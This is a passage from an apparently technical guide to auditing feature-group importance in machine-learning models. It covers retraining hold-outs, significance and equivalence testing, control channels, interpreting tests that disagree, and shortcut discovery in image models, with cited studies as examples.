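|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |

With three runs per arm, the exact test cannot reach the 5 per cent level even if every run in one arm beats every run in the other. The 66-run plan is therefore a screen. An auditor who wants a firm answer should add runs for the few hold-outs that matter to the decision.

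Testing many hold-outs also raises the limit. The six single groups and 15 pairs give 21 comparisons with the full model, and dividing the 5 per cent significance level by 21 moves the limit for five runs per arm from 0.006 to about 0.011. If the random variation is similar in all 22 arms, estimating it from all of them together lowers the limit to about 0.008.

A non-significant difference does not show that a group has no effect, because a noisy test would give the same result. To claim "no effect", the auditor needs an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a stated margin. The usual version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies inside the margin.

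Tahiliani and colleagues compared their bottom five bands with an arbitrary five in this way. The ordinary test found no significant difference ($p = 0.45$). The 90 per cent interval ran from −0.0027 to 0.0081, just outside their margin of 0.008, so the equivalence test narrowly failed as well ($p = 0.053$). Five runs per arm therefore established neither a difference nor equivalence.

They set the margin at twice the standard deviation between seeds, which is convenient but gives a noisier experiment a more lenient standard. It is better to base the margin on the decision. If a data feed is worth keeping only when it reduces error by at least 1 per cent, the margin should be 1 per cent of the error. Someone who only wants to drop the feed can use just one of the two tests, since an unexpected improvement from dropping it would do no harm.

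### Equally accurate models

Using several seeds measures how much performance varies for a given set of inputs, but not whether the full models rely on the same groups. The auditor should therefore also repeat the frozen tests on at least one other model with similar accuracy and report its scores separately from the deployed model's. Tahiliani and colleagues recommend reporting rankings from two training runs and under two ways of averaging, because changing either the run or the averaging method reversed their retraining result.

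Stability across seeds is not enough by itself. Han and Kim trained one ultrasound model three times. The share of the map inside the ventricle varied by 5.7 per cent, while the area under the curve for predicting dependence varied by only 0.7 per cent. They present this as an advantage of the second measure, but it was stable here because it was close to chance each time. Its three values were 0.515, 0.508 and 0.513, and guessing gives 0.5.

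### Channels with a known answer

The audit uses an input group known to matter as a positive control, and one known not to matter to show how large a score can get by chance. A copy of a real group with its rows shuffled before training works well for the second, because it keeps the group's internal correlations but has no link to the outcome.

Both channels have to be in the data from the start if the auditor wants to use them in the retraining tests. For a deployed model, an auditor can instead attach an artificial channel $z$, with mean 0 and variance 1, to the output:

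$$\hat f'(x, z) = \hat f(x) + \delta z$$

Shuffling $z$ should give a reliance of $2\delta^2$, or exactly 0 when $\delta$ is set to 0. Choosing a $\delta$ that corresponds to the smallest effect of interest tests whether the audit can detect it. This test, a suggestion based on Li and colleagues' simulation, checks only the audit's code and sensitivity, not whether the real inputs were completely removed.

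### When the tests disagree

The tests measure different quantities, so disagreement between them is often informative. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results and a way to check it.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| High reliance, no loss after retraining | Other groups can replace this one | Retrain without the group and its likely substitutes |
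| High reliance, no predictive contribution | The model responds to the group without benefiting, or gains and losses cancel | Compare errors case by case |
| No effect alone, large effect together with another group | Redundancy in the data or saturation in the model | Check their correlation, then score them as one cluster |
| No effect in the frozen model, loss after retraining | Incomplete removal, saturation, or a baseline close to the actual values | Remove every copy and derived column, and change the baseline |
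| Shapley value near zero, large effect of removal | Positive and negative effects cancel | Average the absolute effects |
| High Shapley value, small effect of removal | Several groups share the credit for one signal | Remove those groups together |
| Low average, wide spread | The group matters in a minority of cases | Score those cases separately |
| Equally accurate models give different scores | Training found different solutions | Report the range, and audit the deployed model by itself |

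A study of Chinese share prices fits the first row. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026) ranked seven feature groups by SHAP and by the loss after each was removed. Turnover, a measure of how heavily investors trade a share, came first by SHAP but third by removal. The paper attributes this to momentum and volatility, which can partly replace turnover. Company size came second by SHAP and first by removal, which suggests that nothing else in the data could replace it.

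The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.54, which is not statistically significant with only seven groups. The paper also reports a Kendall correlation of 0.24, meaning the rankings put 13 pairs of groups in the same order and 8 in the opposite order. The differences in performance were also small. The full model had an area under the curve of 0.547, barely better than guessing, and removing company size lowered it by 0.009. Removing turnover together with momentum and volatility would directly test the proposed explanation.

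*ModelLens* (2026) describes a system that recommends machine-learning models for a task, using inputs that include each model's name and description. The name and description were each useful alone, but each added less when the other was present. Shapley-style scores revealed this overlap, which was hidden when inputs were removed one at a time.

Each of these patterns can have more than one cause. High reliance with no loss after retraining could mean that other inputs replaced the group, or that the model responds to the group without benefiting from it. If the group's predictive contribution is clearly positive, the model does benefit from it, so replacement is the more likely explanation.

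### Groups nobody defined

The procedure tests only the groups on the auditor's list. Putting every remaining input into one "everything else" group at least shows whether the list left out something important. This does not help if the signal is spread across the groups, as when a hospital's scanner settings leave faint traces all over an image.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) describes how to find candidate regions for one kind of missing group, shortcuts. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general, such as a water background in photographs of water birds. The method trains two models besides the one under audit. A reference model learns the same task from roughly balanced data, where the background is a weak predictor of the type of bird. An attribute model learns to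 predict the background.

They divide each image into a grid and rank the cells by attribution score for all three models. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the rankings from the audited, attribute and reference models. The shortcut score for an image is

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w})$$

where $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that a linear fit on $w$ leaves unexplained, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high score means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise similar places for reasons that the reference model does not share. The correlation is a sum over cells, so each cell's term shows where the agreement comes from. Achara and colleagues then sort the resulting maps into recurring patterns. An average over the whole dataset could hide a pattern that occurs in only some images.

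The patterns and their error rates were learned on half of each test set and used to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets, the 20 per cent of images ranked riskiest contained well over 20 per cent of the errors. The patterns are therefore useful for deciding which images to inspect, but this result does not show that the highlighted regions caused the errors.

The removal tests gave weaker support. Achara and colleagues masked an eighth of each image at a time. In nearly every comparison, masking the regions linked to the real task lowered accuracy more than masking random regions. Masking the shortcut regions had less effect, and the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups shrank in some datasets and grew in others. They caution that these tests are not conclusive, because masked images differ from the training data and the masks do not show where shortcut information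 travels inside the model.

The method also requires someone to name the suspicious attribute and label it. The experiments used deliberately strong correlations, with 80 to 98 per cent of the training images in each class following the shortcut. Because the method starts from attribution maps, it can miss whatever those maps miss. The regions it finds are best treated as new groups for the audit, which then removes each group completely and compares the result with a matched control, using images that played no part in finding the regions.

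### Larger interactions and models too costly to retrain

Holding out single groups and pairs can still miss a signal that three groups share. Adding all 20 triples to the six-group plan raises the total from 66 to 126 training runs. Training on each group alone, with three seeds, would instead add only 18 runs. If three groups each do nearly as well alone as the full set does, they probably carry the same signal, and the auditor can hold them out together. This is an inference from the worked models with copies, and it would fail for a signal that appears only in combinations, such as one that either of two pairs of groups can supply.

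Running the frozen model with every combination of groups removed covers interactions of any size. This is impossible with dozens of groups, so the best available check is to remove large clusters of groups and compare each cluster's effect with the sum of its groups' individual effects. A large gap shows that interactions exist, but not which groups are responsible.

Some models are too expensive to retrain even a few times. A smaller model or a shorter training run can suggest which hold-outs are worth paying for, but the weak agreement in Papillon and Miolane's comparison is a reason not to treat its scores as final. Pinterest tested only two candidate sets, of two and eight features, by retraining its large ranking model without them. In a three-week experiment on live traffic, clicks, closer looks and saved images did not fall significantly. Pinterest removed the eight features on that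 basis, although finding no significant fall is not the same as testing for equivalence.

If retraining is not possible, the audit can still measure reliance and predictive contribution in the running model. It should report necessity as untested, as Li and colleagues did for the dose claim.
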